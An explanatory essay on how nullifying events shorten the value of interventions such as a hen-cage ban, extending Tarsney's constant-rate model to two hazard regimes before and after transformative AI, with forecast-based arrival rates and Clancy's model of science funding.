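# Models in which the rate of nullifying events changes when transformative AI arrives

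## Nullifying events and the rate at which effects fade

A nullifying event is one after which it no longer matters, in expectation, whether an earlier attempt to improve the world (an "intervention") succeeded. The intervention stops adding value when such an event occurs, so estimating its long-run value requires an assumption about how often these events happen. Some models let that rate change with the arrival of transformative AI, which is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Its arrival could erase the effects of earlier actions, and it could also lock in whatever remains for a very long time.

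Suppose a state votes today to ban cages for laying hens. The vote may make a difference for much less time than the law stays in force. If a later legislature repeals the ban in eight years, the difference ends then. But it also ends in year eight if that legislature would have passed the ban itself had today's vote failed. From then on, the hens would live without cages whichever way today's vote went, even if the law stands for another century.

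### Two ways for a difference to end

Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses nullifying events to test this view against the worry that nobody can predict such effects well enough. He concentrates on what he calls persistent-difference strategies. Someone who follows such a strategy tries to bring about a state of the world, S, that is better in expectation than its absence and would not otherwise have come about. They hope that the world will then stay in S when it would otherwise have stayed out of it.

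A nullifying event puts the world into S (a positive event) or out of S (a negative event), whatever state it was in before. Tarsney's working example is the survival of civilisation, so S is the existence of an intelligent civilisation somewhere in the part of the universe reachable from Earth. A self-destructive war or a lethal pathogen would be a negative event. If humans had died out, the evolution of another intelligent species on Earth or the arrival of settlers from elsewhere would be a positive event. In a 2022 critique of the paper, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry give the example of a donor who reduces the risk of nuclear war. The good he did would end if an asteroid later wiped out advanced civilisation or if a successor species evolved.

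Positive nullifying events are easy to overlook because nothing bad happens in them. They count because we measure an intervention's value by comparing the history with it to the history without it. A negative event reduces the better history to the level of the worse one, while a positive event raises the worse history to the level of the better one. Afterwards both histories are in the same state, and what follows depends only on later events. The words "in expectation" allow for lingering effects. The hen ban may have shifted egg prices or ended a few political careers, but there is no reason to expect such effects to be good rather than bad on balance.

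Tarsney's full term is "exogenous nullifying events", meaning that their probability does not depend on whether the intervention goes ahead. A war that a civilisation brings upon itself still qualifies. This restriction matters for laws, because a ban that provokes its own repeal campaign violates it. The choice of S also determines which events can end the difference. Only legislators, voters and courts can end it if S is "the ban is in force", but if S is "no hens live in cages", a cheap egg substitute that leads farmers to stop keeping hens also ends it, even if the law doesn't change.

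According to Tarsney, the expected value of a persistent-difference strategy depends on four factors:

| Factor | What it requires | In the case of the hen ban |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | At a given time, the world is significantly better in expectation in S than out of it | Hens are better off in each year without cages |
| Tractability | People can significantly raise the probability that the world is in S at some future time | A campaign can win votes for the ban |
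| Persistence | Once the world is in S, it has a low probability per unit of time of leaving | Repeal is unlikely |
| Complement persistence | Once the world is out of S, it has a low probability per unit of time of entering | If the ban fails today, later passage is unlikely |

He concentrates on persistence and complement persistence for two reasons. First, simple estimates of long-term value are so large that doubts about importance or tractability rarely reduce them enough to change the conclusion, but doubts about duration can reduce them by many orders of magnitude. Second, pessimism about how long changes last counts mainly against long-term projects, while general pessimism about changing the world counts equally against short-term and long-term projects.

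*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) divides the same quantity differently. It multiplies the value of each extra year (significance) by how long the feature lasts (persistence) and by the share of that duration that exists only because of the decision (contingency). Suppose the hen ban lasts 100 years, and without today's vote it would have come 30 years later and ended on the same date. Persistence is 100 years, contingency is 0.3, and the vote is worth 30 years of the ban. A low complement persistence in Tarsney's scheme corresponds to a low contingency here. Calculating the product requires an expected duration, and one way to get this is from a rate of nullifying events.

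Some efforts are not easily classed as having either persistent or non-persistent effects. Faster economic growth, for example, leaves people at every later date somewhat further along than they would have been, but it does not move the world into a state that it then stays in. Tarsney sets such speed-ups aside.

### From a yearly rate to a total value

The hazard rate of an event is the probability per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Let r be the combined hazard rate of negative and positive nullifying events. If r is 1% a year, the difference made by the hen ban has a 99% chance of outlasting its first year, a 98% chance of outlasting its second (0.99 × 0.99) and a 37% chance of outlasting a century (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times). In continuous time, the probability that no nullifying event has occurred by time t is exp(−rt), which is the expression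 Tarsney uses.

An effect fades at the sum of the negative and positive rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban in force has a 0.4% chance of repeal each year, and a missing ban has a 0.6% chance of passing. A ban that passes today then has about a 75% chance of being in force in a hundred years, including cases where it is repealed and re-enacted, while a ban that fails today has about a 38% chance. The effect of today's vote is the difference, 37 percentage points, which equals exp(−1), the survival probability for a combined rate of 1% over 100 years. Treating the 75% as the effect would overstate it by a factor of two.

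Freitas-Groff measured such a gap in a Stanford dissertation by comparing policies that narrowly passed in US state referendums since 1900 with policies that narrowly failed, reasoning that close votes sort otherwise similar proposals almost at random. According to Stanford IRiSS, a social science institute at the university, the policies that narrowly passed were 40 percentage points more likely to be operative 20, 40 or 100 years later.

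A gap of 40 points after 100 years corresponds to a constant r of about 0.9% a year, but the same gap after only 20 years corresponds to about 4.6% a year. The differences seem to fade fast in the first two decades and hardly at all afterwards, which could happen because policies become more secure with age, or because the sample mixes fragile policies with nearly permanent ones. A constant rate of 1% therefore roughly matches the gap at 100 years but overstates it at 20 years. The data also cover only whether a policy is operative. Real effects may fade faster, because a policy can remain operative long after it has stopped changing anything.

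To turn the rate into a total, let the difference be worth a constant amount v in every year that it lasts. Its expected value at time t is v × exp(−rt), the yearly value times the chance that the difference still exists. Adding this up over all future time gives

∫ v · exp(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to infinity, = v / r.

For r = 1% a year, the total is v / 0.01 = 100v, or a hundred years' worth of the hen ban's benefits, because the ban makes a difference for an average of 1/r = 100 years. The median is shorter, about 69 years, because a minority of very long-lived cases pulls up the average. The first century supplies 63 of the hundred years' worth of benefits, and the first 460 years supply about 99. Because the rate is constant, if the ban still makes a difference after 50 years, its expected value from then on is again 100v.

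All this assumes the intervention succeeds, which is rarely certain. Tarsney writes p for how much the intervention changes the probability that the world is in S when the clock starts. This change can be negative. A campaign that raises the hen ban's chances from 50% to 55% has a p of 0.05, so it is worth 0.05 × 100v = 5v.

In the simpler of Tarsney's two models, the steady state model, humanity stays on Earth and the yearly value is constant. The total is p × v / r, except that he stops the sum after 500 million years, roughly the earliest point at which a brighter Sun might make the planet uninhabitable. The cut-off noticeably changes the total only if r is so small that a difference could plausibly last that long. In his other model, humanity settles the stars and the yearly value grows, which makes the total far more sensitive to r.

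In both, r acts like a discount rate in economics, but the justification is different. A distant year counts for less because the intervention is less likely to matter by then, although the welfare of people alive then keeps its full weight.

### A constant rate that starts in a thousand years

Tarsney treats r, the rate of nullifying events, as constant partly to keep the model simple and partly because he chooses, within reason, the empirical assumptions least favourable to longtermism. Many people believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk of existential catastrophe is high but will fall if humanity survives. A falling rate would make lasting differences worth more, so assuming a constant rate is the cautious choice.

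He is also not convinced that the rate of nullifying events will fall. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but it would offer limited protection, if any, against engineered pathogens or artificial superintelligence. Most of the existential risks that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago, and future technologies may bring others.

A further reason is that his model starts at the boundary between the near and the far future, which he puts 1,000 years from now, in the year 3022. He assumes that beyond that boundary people may be able to predict broad trends but lack the fine-grained information needed for a detailed causal model of an intervention's effects. If there is a time of perils, it will plausibly be over by then. Thornley also notes in *Summary*, a short account of the paper, that a constant rate after the first thousand years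 is compatible with a risk that declines in the near future.

Since p is the change in the probability that S holds at the end of those thousand years, it already accounts for whatever happens during them. A difference that disappears in 2090, for example, adds nothing to p. Friedman and colleagues are therefore mistaken, strictly speaking, when they object that the model simply assumes the intervention's effect lasts a thousand years before it begins to deal with persistence.

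But the objection does apply to the way Tarsney estimates p. He supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the thousand years by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to the task. He then assumes that a $1 million grant achieves a share of that increase proportional to the labour it could buy, which gives a p of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. This estimate is deliberately tiny, but its derivation doesn't account for how quickly effects fade between now and 3022, which is the period that matters to a sceptic about persistence.

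For an ordinary law, the boundary is a more practical problem. If nullifying events occur at a rate of 1% a year, the chance that the hen ban still makes a difference after 1,000 years is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Practically all of its value comes before Tarsney starts counting, so valuing such a law with v / r requires counting from today. Tarsney suspects that r is significantly higher for institutional reforms and changes in social values than for the survival of civilisation, since people can more easily undo a reform, or achieve it later if it fails now.

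If transformative AI arrives this century, it will arrive within the millennium that Tarsney's model covers with p. The rate r applies only from 3022, long after that arrival. Using his nullifying events to study the arrival of AI therefore requires adapting his model. The adaptation keeps his definitions and the exponential survival curve within any period of constant risk, but it measures time from the present instead of from 3022.

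Starting earlier removes part of Tarsney's case for a constant rate. A flat average is a reasonable assumption for a period about which nobody knows anything specific, but people do know specific things about the coming decades, including that a technology under development might change how long laws, institutions and civilisations last. Tarsney lists "plausible forms of time-dependence" in the rate among the improvements he leaves to future work. The simplest such form has one constant rate before transformative AI arrives and another after it.

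## A model with two rates: before and after transformative AI

The two-rate formula in this section is an original derivation, not a published result, and most of the numbers in its examples are illustrative.

A regime is a period in which the rate of nullifying events stays the same. The model has two regimes, and the arrival of transformative AI separates them. Six quantities describe it:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
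|---|---|---|
| r0 | Pre-arrival rate: the yearly rate of nullifying events before transformative AI, not counting the arrival itself | 0.01 |
| λ | Arrival rate: the yearly rate at which transformative AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet | 0.05 |
| q | Carry-over: the share of the intervention's difference that survives the arrival | 0.01 |
| r1 | Post-arrival rate: the yearly rate of nullifying events after transformative AI | 0.0001 |
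| v0 | What the difference is worth per year before the arrival | 1 |
| v1 | What the difference is worth per year after the arrival | 1 |

For the hen ban, a q of 0.01 could mean a 1% chance that the ban's effect survives the arrival intact, or a certainty that the effect shrinks to a hundredth of its size. Only the expected share of the effect that survives matters here. Strictly, q is a difference between two probabilities, because the better state might also come about after the arrival without the intervention.

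Like v/r, the formula gives the value of a successful intervention, so multiply it by p for one that may fail.

### A known arrival date

Suppose that transformative AI will arrive in exactly T years. Until then the effect of the hen ban fades at the rate r0, as in the constant-rate model, but the sum stops at year T:

∫ v0 · exp(−r0t) dt, from t = 0 to T, = (v0/r0) × [1 − exp(−r0T)].

With r0 = 0.01 and T = 20, this comes to 18.1 years' worth of the ban's benefits.

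The chance that the ban still makes a difference on the eve of the arrival is exp(−r0T), or 82%. A share q of that difference survives. From then on nullifying events occur at the constant rate r1, so a surviving difference is worth v1/r1, for the same reason that a constant rate r gave v/r. The total is

V(T) = (v0/r0) × [1 − exp(−r0T)] + exp(−r0T) × q × v1/r1.

In the example, the part after the arrival is 0.819 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 81.9, and the total is 100.

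### An uncertain arrival date

In reality, nobody knows T. Hamilton (2005) discusses the same difficulty with economic data in *Regime-Switching Models*. When a series changes its average level at some date, using one equation before that date and another after it describes the probabilities poorly, because nobody could have predicted the break with certainty. The model therefore also needs to include the probability of a change of regime.

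Suppose transformative AI arrives at a constant rate λ. The ban works as it does today until either a nullifying event occurs or transformative AI arrives. The chance that neither has happened by time t is exp(−r0t) × exp(−λt) = exp(−(r0 + λ)t). Adding up v0 times this chance over all future time gives the pre-arrival term, v0/(r0 + λ).

Value after the arrival requires that AI arrives while the difference still exists. At time t this happens at the rate λ × exp(−(r0 + λ)t), and the sum over all t is λ/(r0 + λ). If the arrival rate is five times the rate of nullifying events, for example, the arrival comes first in five cases out of six. Multiplying by q × v1/r1, as before, gives the post-arrival term. The formula is therefore

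V = v0/(r0 + λ) + [λ/(r0 + λ)] × q × v1/r1.

The pre-arrival term is the yearly value times the average number of years until either the effect ends or transformative AI arrives. The post-arrival term is the chance that transformative AI arrives before any nullifying event, times the share of the difference that survives the arrival, times the value of a surviving difference from then on.

With the values in the table, the pre-arrival term is 1/0.06 = 16.7 and the post-arrival term is 0.833 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 83.3. They sum to 100, which equals v0/r0, the value of the ban if transformative AI never arrived.

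The two cases have the same total expected value, but it is spread very differently over time. Without AI, half of the ban's expected value comes in the first 69 years. With AI, half of it comes more than 5,000 years from now. If q is the chance that the effect survives intact, the later value also depends on an outcome with a probability of 1 in 120 (0.833 × 0.01). A person who distrusts small probabilities of very large benefits would not value the two cases equally.

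### When the arrival raises an effect's value

The tie is no accident of the chosen λ. The pre-arrival term v0/(r0 + λ) equals [r0/(r0 + λ)] × v0/r0, so the formula can also take the form

V = [r0/(r0 + λ)] × (v0/r0) + [λ/(r0 + λ)] × (q × v1/r1).

The two weights in square brackets add up to one, so V is a weighted average of v0/r0, the effect's value if transformative AI never arrives, and q × v1/r1, the effect's value just before transformative AI arrives. The prospect of transformative AI therefore lowers an effect's value if q × v1/r1 is below v0/r0, raises it if q × v1/r1 is higher, and makes no difference if the two are equal, as in the example.

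To see why, suppose the hen ban still makes a difference on the evening before transformative AI might arrive. From then on, that difference is worth v0/r0 if transformative AI never arrives, and q × v1/r1 if it arrives the next morning.

If the yearly value stays the same, the condition for a gain simplifies to q > r1/r0. The rate of nullifying events must fall by a larger factor than the effect does when transformative AI arrives. If the arrival erases half of the effect, the rate must fall by more than half, and if it erases 99%, the rate must fall more than a hundredfold. If the effect survives in full, any reduction in the rate produces a gain.

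The break-even q is inversely proportional to v1, the yearly value after transformative AI arrives. If farmers keep half as many hens after the arrival, v1 is half of v0 and the break-even q in the example doubles to 2%. For the survival of civilisation, v1 could instead be higher than v0. Tarsney considers a future in which the Solar System supports 100 times as much value as it does today. If v1 were 100 times v0, the break-even q would be 0.01%.

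The arrival rate λ does not appear in the condition, so two people who disagree about when AI will arrive can still agree on whether its arrival raises or lowers the value of an effect. The date only determines how much weight the post-arrival value gets. This holds for any probability distribution over arrival dates, because V(T) is also a weighted average of the same two values, with weight exp(−r0T) on the post-arrival one, and averaging over dates changes only that weight.

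The result holds only if the arrival date is independent of the nullifying events and the intervention doesn't change that date or the later rates. Evaluating a law that slows AI development requires a wider calculation, because the law also alters the prospects of every other effect.

### From forecasts to an arrival rate

If λ is constant, the chance that AI has not arrived by time t is exp(−λt). This chance is one half at the median date, so λ equals ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the number of years to the median.

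Current medians differ widely. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), including one from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost. Its median forecast, from a survey in April and May 2026, is 2050, which is 24 years away and gives a λ of 0.029.

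At the other end, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project expect the change almost at once. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They wrote in November 2026 and assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Taking the middle of their range puts the median at the end of 2027, about 1.1 years away, and λ at 0.61. (Such a rate means a 46% chance of arrival within a year, since 1 − exp(−0.61) = 0.46. For small rates like r0 the two numbers are practically the same.)

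Here is what the two forecasts imply if everything else stays as in the example:

| | LEAP panel | Lifland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2050 | End of 2027 |
| λ | 0.029 | 0.61 |
| Pre-arrival term | 25.7 | 1.6 |
| Chance that the arrival comes before a nullifying event | 74% | 98% |
| Post-arrival term | 74.3 | 98.4 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Moving from the later forecast to the earlier one divides the pre-arrival term by 16 but raises the post-arrival term by only a third. An even earlier arrival couldn't raise the post-arrival term much further, because the chance that multiplies it is already close to one. A tenfold reduction in r1 multiplies the post-arrival term by ten under either forecast and doesn't change the pre-arrival term. Disputes about timelines therefore matter mostly for near-term value, and disputes about r1 matter for long-term value.

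Timelines matter more to the long-term value of fragile effects. Freitas-Groff's referendum data suggest an r0 of 4.6% a year for the first 20 years. At that rate, an effect has a 39% chance of lasting until transformative AI arrives under the LEAP median and a 93% chance under the other median. Campaigners who expect transformative AI soon have less reason to worry about whether their achievements would last a century without it.

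All these conversions are rough. The 2050 median in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. The chance of AGI arriving by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% than 50%, which lowers λ to about 0.021.

The forecasts also concern different milestones, a point the blogger thezvi makes about the current debate in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, whereas Lifland and colleagues consider it likely. The switch in the model happens when society changes, not when a laboratory finishes a system, so none of these milestones matches it exactly. If society took another five years to change, λ would fall from 0.61 to 0.11 under the short forecast, but only from 0.029 to 0.024 under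 the long one.

A constant λ may also give the wrong distribution of arrival dates. Anthony (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus when the first general AI system will be devised. In late October 2025 their median was June 2033, with a quarter of the probability before October 2028 and a quarter after June 2045. A constant rate with the same median, 0.091 a year, puts those quartiles at about the end of 2028 and January 2041. It matches the forecast well in the near future but gives a late arrival less probability than the forecast does. For an effect with an r0 of 1% the error is small, because the chance of lasting until January 2041 is 86% and the chance of lasting until June 2045 is 82%.

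Under a constant rate, the median arrival date should also move a year later for every year that passes without transformative AI. On Metaculus it moved earlier instead. By March 2026 it was September 2032, according to a copy of the question in the Longterm Wiki. Forecasters were still learning about λ, so any estimate of it needs regular updating.

### Dangerous and gradual transitions

The arrival might take years, and during those years an intervention's achievements might be unusually likely to be nullified. Suppose nullifying events occur at a rate of 30% a year for the first five years after the arrival, before the rate settles at r1. How much of the difference would be left?

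Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the standard formula for such cases. The chance of surviving to a given date is exp(−X), where X is the total hazard accumulated up to then. Their hazard is existential catastrophe, but the same formula works for nullifying events of any kind. Here X is 0.30 × 5 = 1.5, and exp(−1.5) is 22%. (A chance of exactly 30% in each calendar year would leave only 17%, because a continuous rate of 30% corresponds to a yearly chance of 26%.)

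We can include this dangerous period in q instead of adding a third regime. If 5% of the difference would survive the arrival itself and 22% of that would survive the next five years, q is 0.05 × 0.22 = 0.011. This ignores any value produced during the five years, which is at most 2.6 years' worth, compared with the 10,000 years' worth that follow if the difference survives.

Conversely, a q of 0.01 corresponds to an accumulated hazard of −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.6, so an arrival that leaves 1% of an effect reduces it as much as 460 years at the pre-arrival rate of 1% a year.

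The same division appears in work on extinction. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates state risks, which build up as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, from step risks, which occur once, with a particular event. Asteroids are a state risk, and the creation of superintelligent AI is a step risk. In the two-rate model, r0 and r1 cover the hazards that build up with time, and q covers the one-off hazard of the transition.

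Now suppose that the rate changes gradually, with no single day of arrival. Let it follow any path h(t) until some year T*, after which it stays at r1. The chance of surviving to T* is exp(−H), where H is the sum of h(t) over all the years up to then. What survives is worth v1/r1, so the long-term part of the value is

exp(−H) × v1/r1.

A one-off loss along the way multiplies this by q. The shape of the path affects the long-term part only through H. For example, if the rate falls in a straight line from 1% to 0.01% over 30 years, H is 0.15 and 86% of the effect survives. An abrupt switch after 15 years gives the same H. A gradual arrival can still change how much value comes during those 30 years, but that is at most 30 years' worth.

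The speed of the transition matters only if it changes the total hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from being at a certain level of technology, passing through that level twice as fast halves the total hazard. The five dangerous years become two and a half, and 47% of the effect survives instead of 22%. If each new development carries a fixed risk, doubling the speed doubles the yearly rate and halves the time, so 22% survives either way. If developments are more dangerous together than one after another, going faster can raise the total hazard. For example, if the yearly rate rises with the square of the speed, doubling the speed means only 5% survives. They add that policy complicates these results, since people who expect faster growth may also be willing to spend more on safety.

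The basic formula treats q as constant, but q could also depend on the date of the arrival. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a very uncertain guess that a superintelligent AI created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would reduce this by about one percentage point. If only such a catastrophe would erase an effect at the arrival, waiting 25 years raises the effect's q from 0.50 to 0.75. At an r0 of 1%, 22% of the effect disappears during the wait, but the product of q and the fraction remaining still rises from 0.50 to 0.58. A later arrival therefore increases the long-term value of such an effect, whereas it would reduce that value if q were constant.

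### How it differs from other hazard models

Statisticians have long used hazard rates that change in steps. Rodríguez's lecture notes *The Piece-Wise Exponential Model* divide time into intervals and assume a constant hazard within each. The total hazard is the sum of each interval's rate times the years spent in it. Because survival depends on this total, crude steps can work surprisingly well. In Rodríguez's illustration, four steps only roughly match a smoothly falling hazard, but the resulting survival curve is indistinguishable from the true one.

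If the arrival date of transformative AI is known, the two-rate model is a piecewise exponential model with two intervals and a sudden loss at the boundary. If the date is uncertain, the boundary is random. The big practical difference from a study of deaths, where analysts can observe people in every interval, is that nobody has observed anything in the interval after transformative AI.

The two-rate model can be confused with a model in which the rate is constant but unknown. Tarsney notes in a footnote that an unknown constant rate behaves like a falling one. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year. The expected rate is then about 0.5% at the start. If no nullifying event happens for 100 years, the low rate becomes more likely than the high one, and the expected rate drops to about 0.28%. It drops because survival is evidence that the world was stable all along, not because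 the world has become more stable.

Learning that transformative AI will arrive next year changes the whole calculation in the two-rate model, but it is no reason to change the estimate of r if the rate is constant but unknown. The models also favour different interventions. With an unknown constant rate, an effect has great long-term value only if it might already be durable. With two rates, even a fragile effect can have great long-term value if it exists when transformative AI arrives and survives the transition.

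Economists usually model changing regimes with Markov switching, in which each regime has a fixed probability of being replaced by another in the next period. Hamilton describes the version with two regimes. A change is permanent if the probability of staying in the new regime is exactly one, as the two-rate model assumes. Hamilton considers this assumption unnatural for many uses. Recessions and financial crises end, and a government that has changed its monetary policy may change it back.

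Could the old regime return after transformative AI? People are unlikely to forget how to build the technology unless civilisation collapses, but the low rate of nullifying events might be easier to lose than the technology. Suppose the old rate returns with a probability of 0.1% a year and then stays for good, and that the return itself does no damage to the effect. In the example, a difference that has survived the arrival is then worth

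(v1 + 0.001 × v0/r0) / (r1 + 0.001) = 1.1/0.0011 = 1,000,

instead of 10,000. The post-arrival term falls from 83.3 to 8.3 and the total from 100 to 25. A return that happens on average once in a thousand years thus removes nine-tenths of the long-term value. Anyone who argues for a very low r1 has to argue that the low rate will itself last for many thousands of years.

Economists can estimate how often regimes return, although Hamilton warns that most data contain too few transitions to easily measure what drives them. But we have no past transition to transformative AI to measure, so estimates of q and r1 have to rest on arguments and comparisons with other upheavals.

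## The arrival of AI as a nullifying event

The simplest assumption about the carry-over q is that nothing survives. If q = 0, the arrival of transformative AI is itself a nullifying event, the post-arrival term of the two-rate formula disappears, and the value of an effect is

V = v0/(r0 + λ).

The arrival rate λ now acts as an extra discount rate. The hen ban keeps only the value it produces before AI arrives, which is 25.7 years of benefits under the LEAP median and 1.6 years under Lifland and colleagues' forecast, instead of 100. The post-arrival rate r1 no longer matters, so a person who accepts q = 0 doesn't need a view on how stable the world will be after AI arrives.

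This assumption appears in both an economic model of science funding and a debate among animal advocates, but people hold it for different reasons. Some expect nothing of today's achievements to remain, while others expect something to remain but cannot tell whether it will do good or harm.

### Clancy's two regimes

Science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also let small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighs these effects by considering a one-year global pause in science. Compared with that pause, a normal year of science eventually raises incomes by about 0.25%, lengthens lives slightly, and starts a period of heightened danger from engineered pathogens one year earlier.

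Clancy allows 20 years for science to turn into technology in the leading countries and another 54 years for that technology to reach the average person worldwide. Forecasting the benefits of science 74 years ahead from past trends makes sense only if the world still works in roughly the same way then.

He therefore imagines two "epistemic regimes". In the present one, past trends are a useful guide to what a policy will do. They stop being useful in the second, perhaps because transformative AI has set off explosive growth, unaligned AI has disempowered humanity, a nuclear war has destroyed civilisation, or the effects of policies have simply become too hard to forecast.

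Each year the world stays in the present regime with a constant probability, which Clancy calls p (it has nothing to do with Tarsney's p). The chance of still being there after t years is p^t. Let n(t) be the number of people alive in year t and u(t) the welfare of each, with hats marking the same quantities outside the present regime. Expected total welfare is then

Σ [p^t · n(t) · u(t) + (1 − p^t) · n̂(t) · û(t)], summed over all years t from 0 onwards.

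To value a year of science, Clancy calculates this sum with and without the pause and takes the difference. He assumes at first that the pause changes neither the chance of leaving the regime nor the expected welfare of people afterwards. The second half of the sum is then the same in both cases and cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on how good or bad the world is after AI arrives.

This leaves the difference in welfare in each year, multiplied by p^t. Clancy applies no other discount, so he would count the welfare of future people in full if he knew the effects of a policy for certain. This is the two-rate model with q = 0 and 1 − p in place of λ, except that Clancy's yearly chance also covers upheavals other than AI.

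### A 2% chance of leaving each year

Clancy sets p at 0.98. A benefit that starts now and would otherwise last forever is then worth 50 years of itself, since 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. The 2% chance of leaving has three parts:

| Way of leaving the present regime | Yearly chance | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | 1.6% | Credences of a panel in 2023 |
| Extinction from causes other than AI | 0.08% | Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, which leave a 1 in 15 chance by 2100 once AI is taken out |
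| A major economic break | 0.3% | One break in the productivity trend in the roughly 300 years since the industrial revolution began |

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation where Clancy was a research fellow, assembled the panel to judge an essay contest on AI. Its members put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at about 10% to about 45%. A 10% chance means a 90% chance of twenty years in a row without it, so p^20 = 0.90 and p = 0.995. A 45% chance gives p^20 = 0.55 and p = 0.971. The panel's range therefore corresponds to a yearly chance of 0.5% to 2.9%. Clancy's yearly chance of 1.6% implies a 27.5% chance by 2043, the midpoint of the panel's range.

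Clancy's second source was a forecasting tournament on existential risk, whose participants' answers implied a chance of leaving of only 0.05% to 0.7% a year. He thought this too low, because the questions stopped at 2100 and because he had counted only catastrophes and explosive growth as ways of leaving.

More recent AI forecasts, by contrast, imply a higher rate than Clancy's 2% a year. At 2%, the present regime has a 22% chance of lasting the 74 years until science produces benefits. Replacing the AI part of his figure with the LEAP panel's λ of 0.029 lowers that chance to 9%. Using the λ from Lifland and colleagues lowers it to practically zero, so a year of ordinary science has almost no value in Clancy's model.

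A higher chance of leaving the present regime also reduces the benefits of science relative to its dangers. The danger from engineered pathogens starts after about 15 years in the model, when the present regime still has a 74% chance of being in place. Discounting therefore reduces the late benefits of science far more than its earlier dangers. Clancy calls 0.98 a conservative choice because it strengthens the case for a pause. Even so, leaving extinction aside, he estimates that a dollar spent on science does roughly 60 to 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

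Clancy is not confident that p is constant. Partly for this reason, he prefers a version of the model in which the health gains from extra science shrink over time, so that the results depend less on the distant future.

### When the policy affects survival

The cancellation fails if a policy can change whether anyone is alive to enter the next regime. A pathogen that killed everybody would also end progress towards transformative AI. Clancy therefore subtracts a further cost from the value of a year of science:

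dₓ × (1 − p)/(1 − p(1 − dₓ)) × E[V*].

Here dₓ is the yearly chance, once the dangerous period has begun, that an engineered pathogen causes extinction or an equally permanent collapse. E[V*] is the expected value of everything that happens after the present regime. An extra year of danger brings a chance dₓ of losing all of that value. The fraction in the middle is the chance that humanity would otherwise have reached the next regime without such a disaster.

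Even for the highest dₓ that Clancy considers, that fraction is 98.9%, because leaving the regime is much more likely each year than extinction by pathogen. The loss is therefore almost exactly dₓ × E[V*], and the 2% discount barely reduces it. Discounting removes the extra income people might have had in the new regime, but almost none of the value of their being there.

Clancy then calculates how valuable the future after the present regime would have to be for a pause to be the better choice. He measures this in years of the present world population's welfare:

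| Source of the extinction estimate | Yearly risk (dₓ) | Break-even, simple health model | Break-even, more realistic health model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 90,964 years | 18,967 years |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.02286% | 472 years | 95 years |

Superforecasters are people with strong records in short-term forecasting tournaments. Five more centuries of a world like today's would be enough to favour a pause on the experts' estimate, but it would take tens of thousands of years on the superforecasters' estimate. Clancy trusts the superforecasters more. He also thinks the dangerous discoveries may already have been made and that faster science might help end the danger sooner. From these judgements, he estimates a chance of about 6% that faster science is not worth the extinction risk, though he warns against taking such precision seriously.

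Each effect of a policy therefore has its own carry-over, q. Clancy's year of science has a q of zero for its effects on income and health and a q close to one for its effect on survival. Someone who says that AI will make a project irrelevant needs to say which of the project's effects they mean.

### Fast and slow interventions

For donors who mainly want to help people or animals alive today, a low q seems to favour quick results. An early arrival of AI cuts the value of interventions that do their good over decades, such as schooling or a better animal welfare law, but hardly affects those that do nearly all their good at once, such as pain relief.

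Suppose a fast intervention costs the same as the hen ban and does five times as much good in its single year as the ban does in each of its years. The ban is still the better purchase under the LEAP median, by 25.7 to 5. Under Lifland and colleagues' forecast, the fast intervention is better, by 5 to 1.6. The two are equal when λ is 0.19, which corresponds to a median arrival 3.6 years away.

Donors can fund both slow and fast projects. The best slow projects can use only so much money, so donors who expect shorter timelines should shift their budgets toward fast projects gradually. Donors who expect some warning could also keep a reserve and spend it on fast interventions in the last year before transformative AI arrives.

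*Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (Harris 2025) lists this shift to immediate results as one of several reasonable responses. It suits people who think they cannot predict what AI will do, or that they can predict it but not influence it. Harris's example is the Shrimp Welfare Project, which works with producers on more humane slaughter. He warns that even many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference, so continuing existing work does not necessarily count as a short-term strategy.

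Vasco Grilo, a commenter who recommends the same charity, estimated that a donation to it takes about 1.6 years to have an effect. If the effect then lasts ten years, a donor who ignores everything more than five years away counts 34% of it, and a donor with a ten-year cutoff counts 84%. A campaign that takes five years to succeed would have no value for the donor with the five-year cutoff.

But a project can still be the better choice even if AI will probably cut its effects short. If a donor thinks the world has a 10% chance of still being recognisable in ten years, a project that produces its benefits then has a higher expected value than one that produces them now if its benefits would be more than ten times as large. The donor might still reject it because they dislike probably achieving nothing. That preference is reasonable, but it is about risk and would apply equally to a project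 with the same chance of success that had nothing to do with AI.

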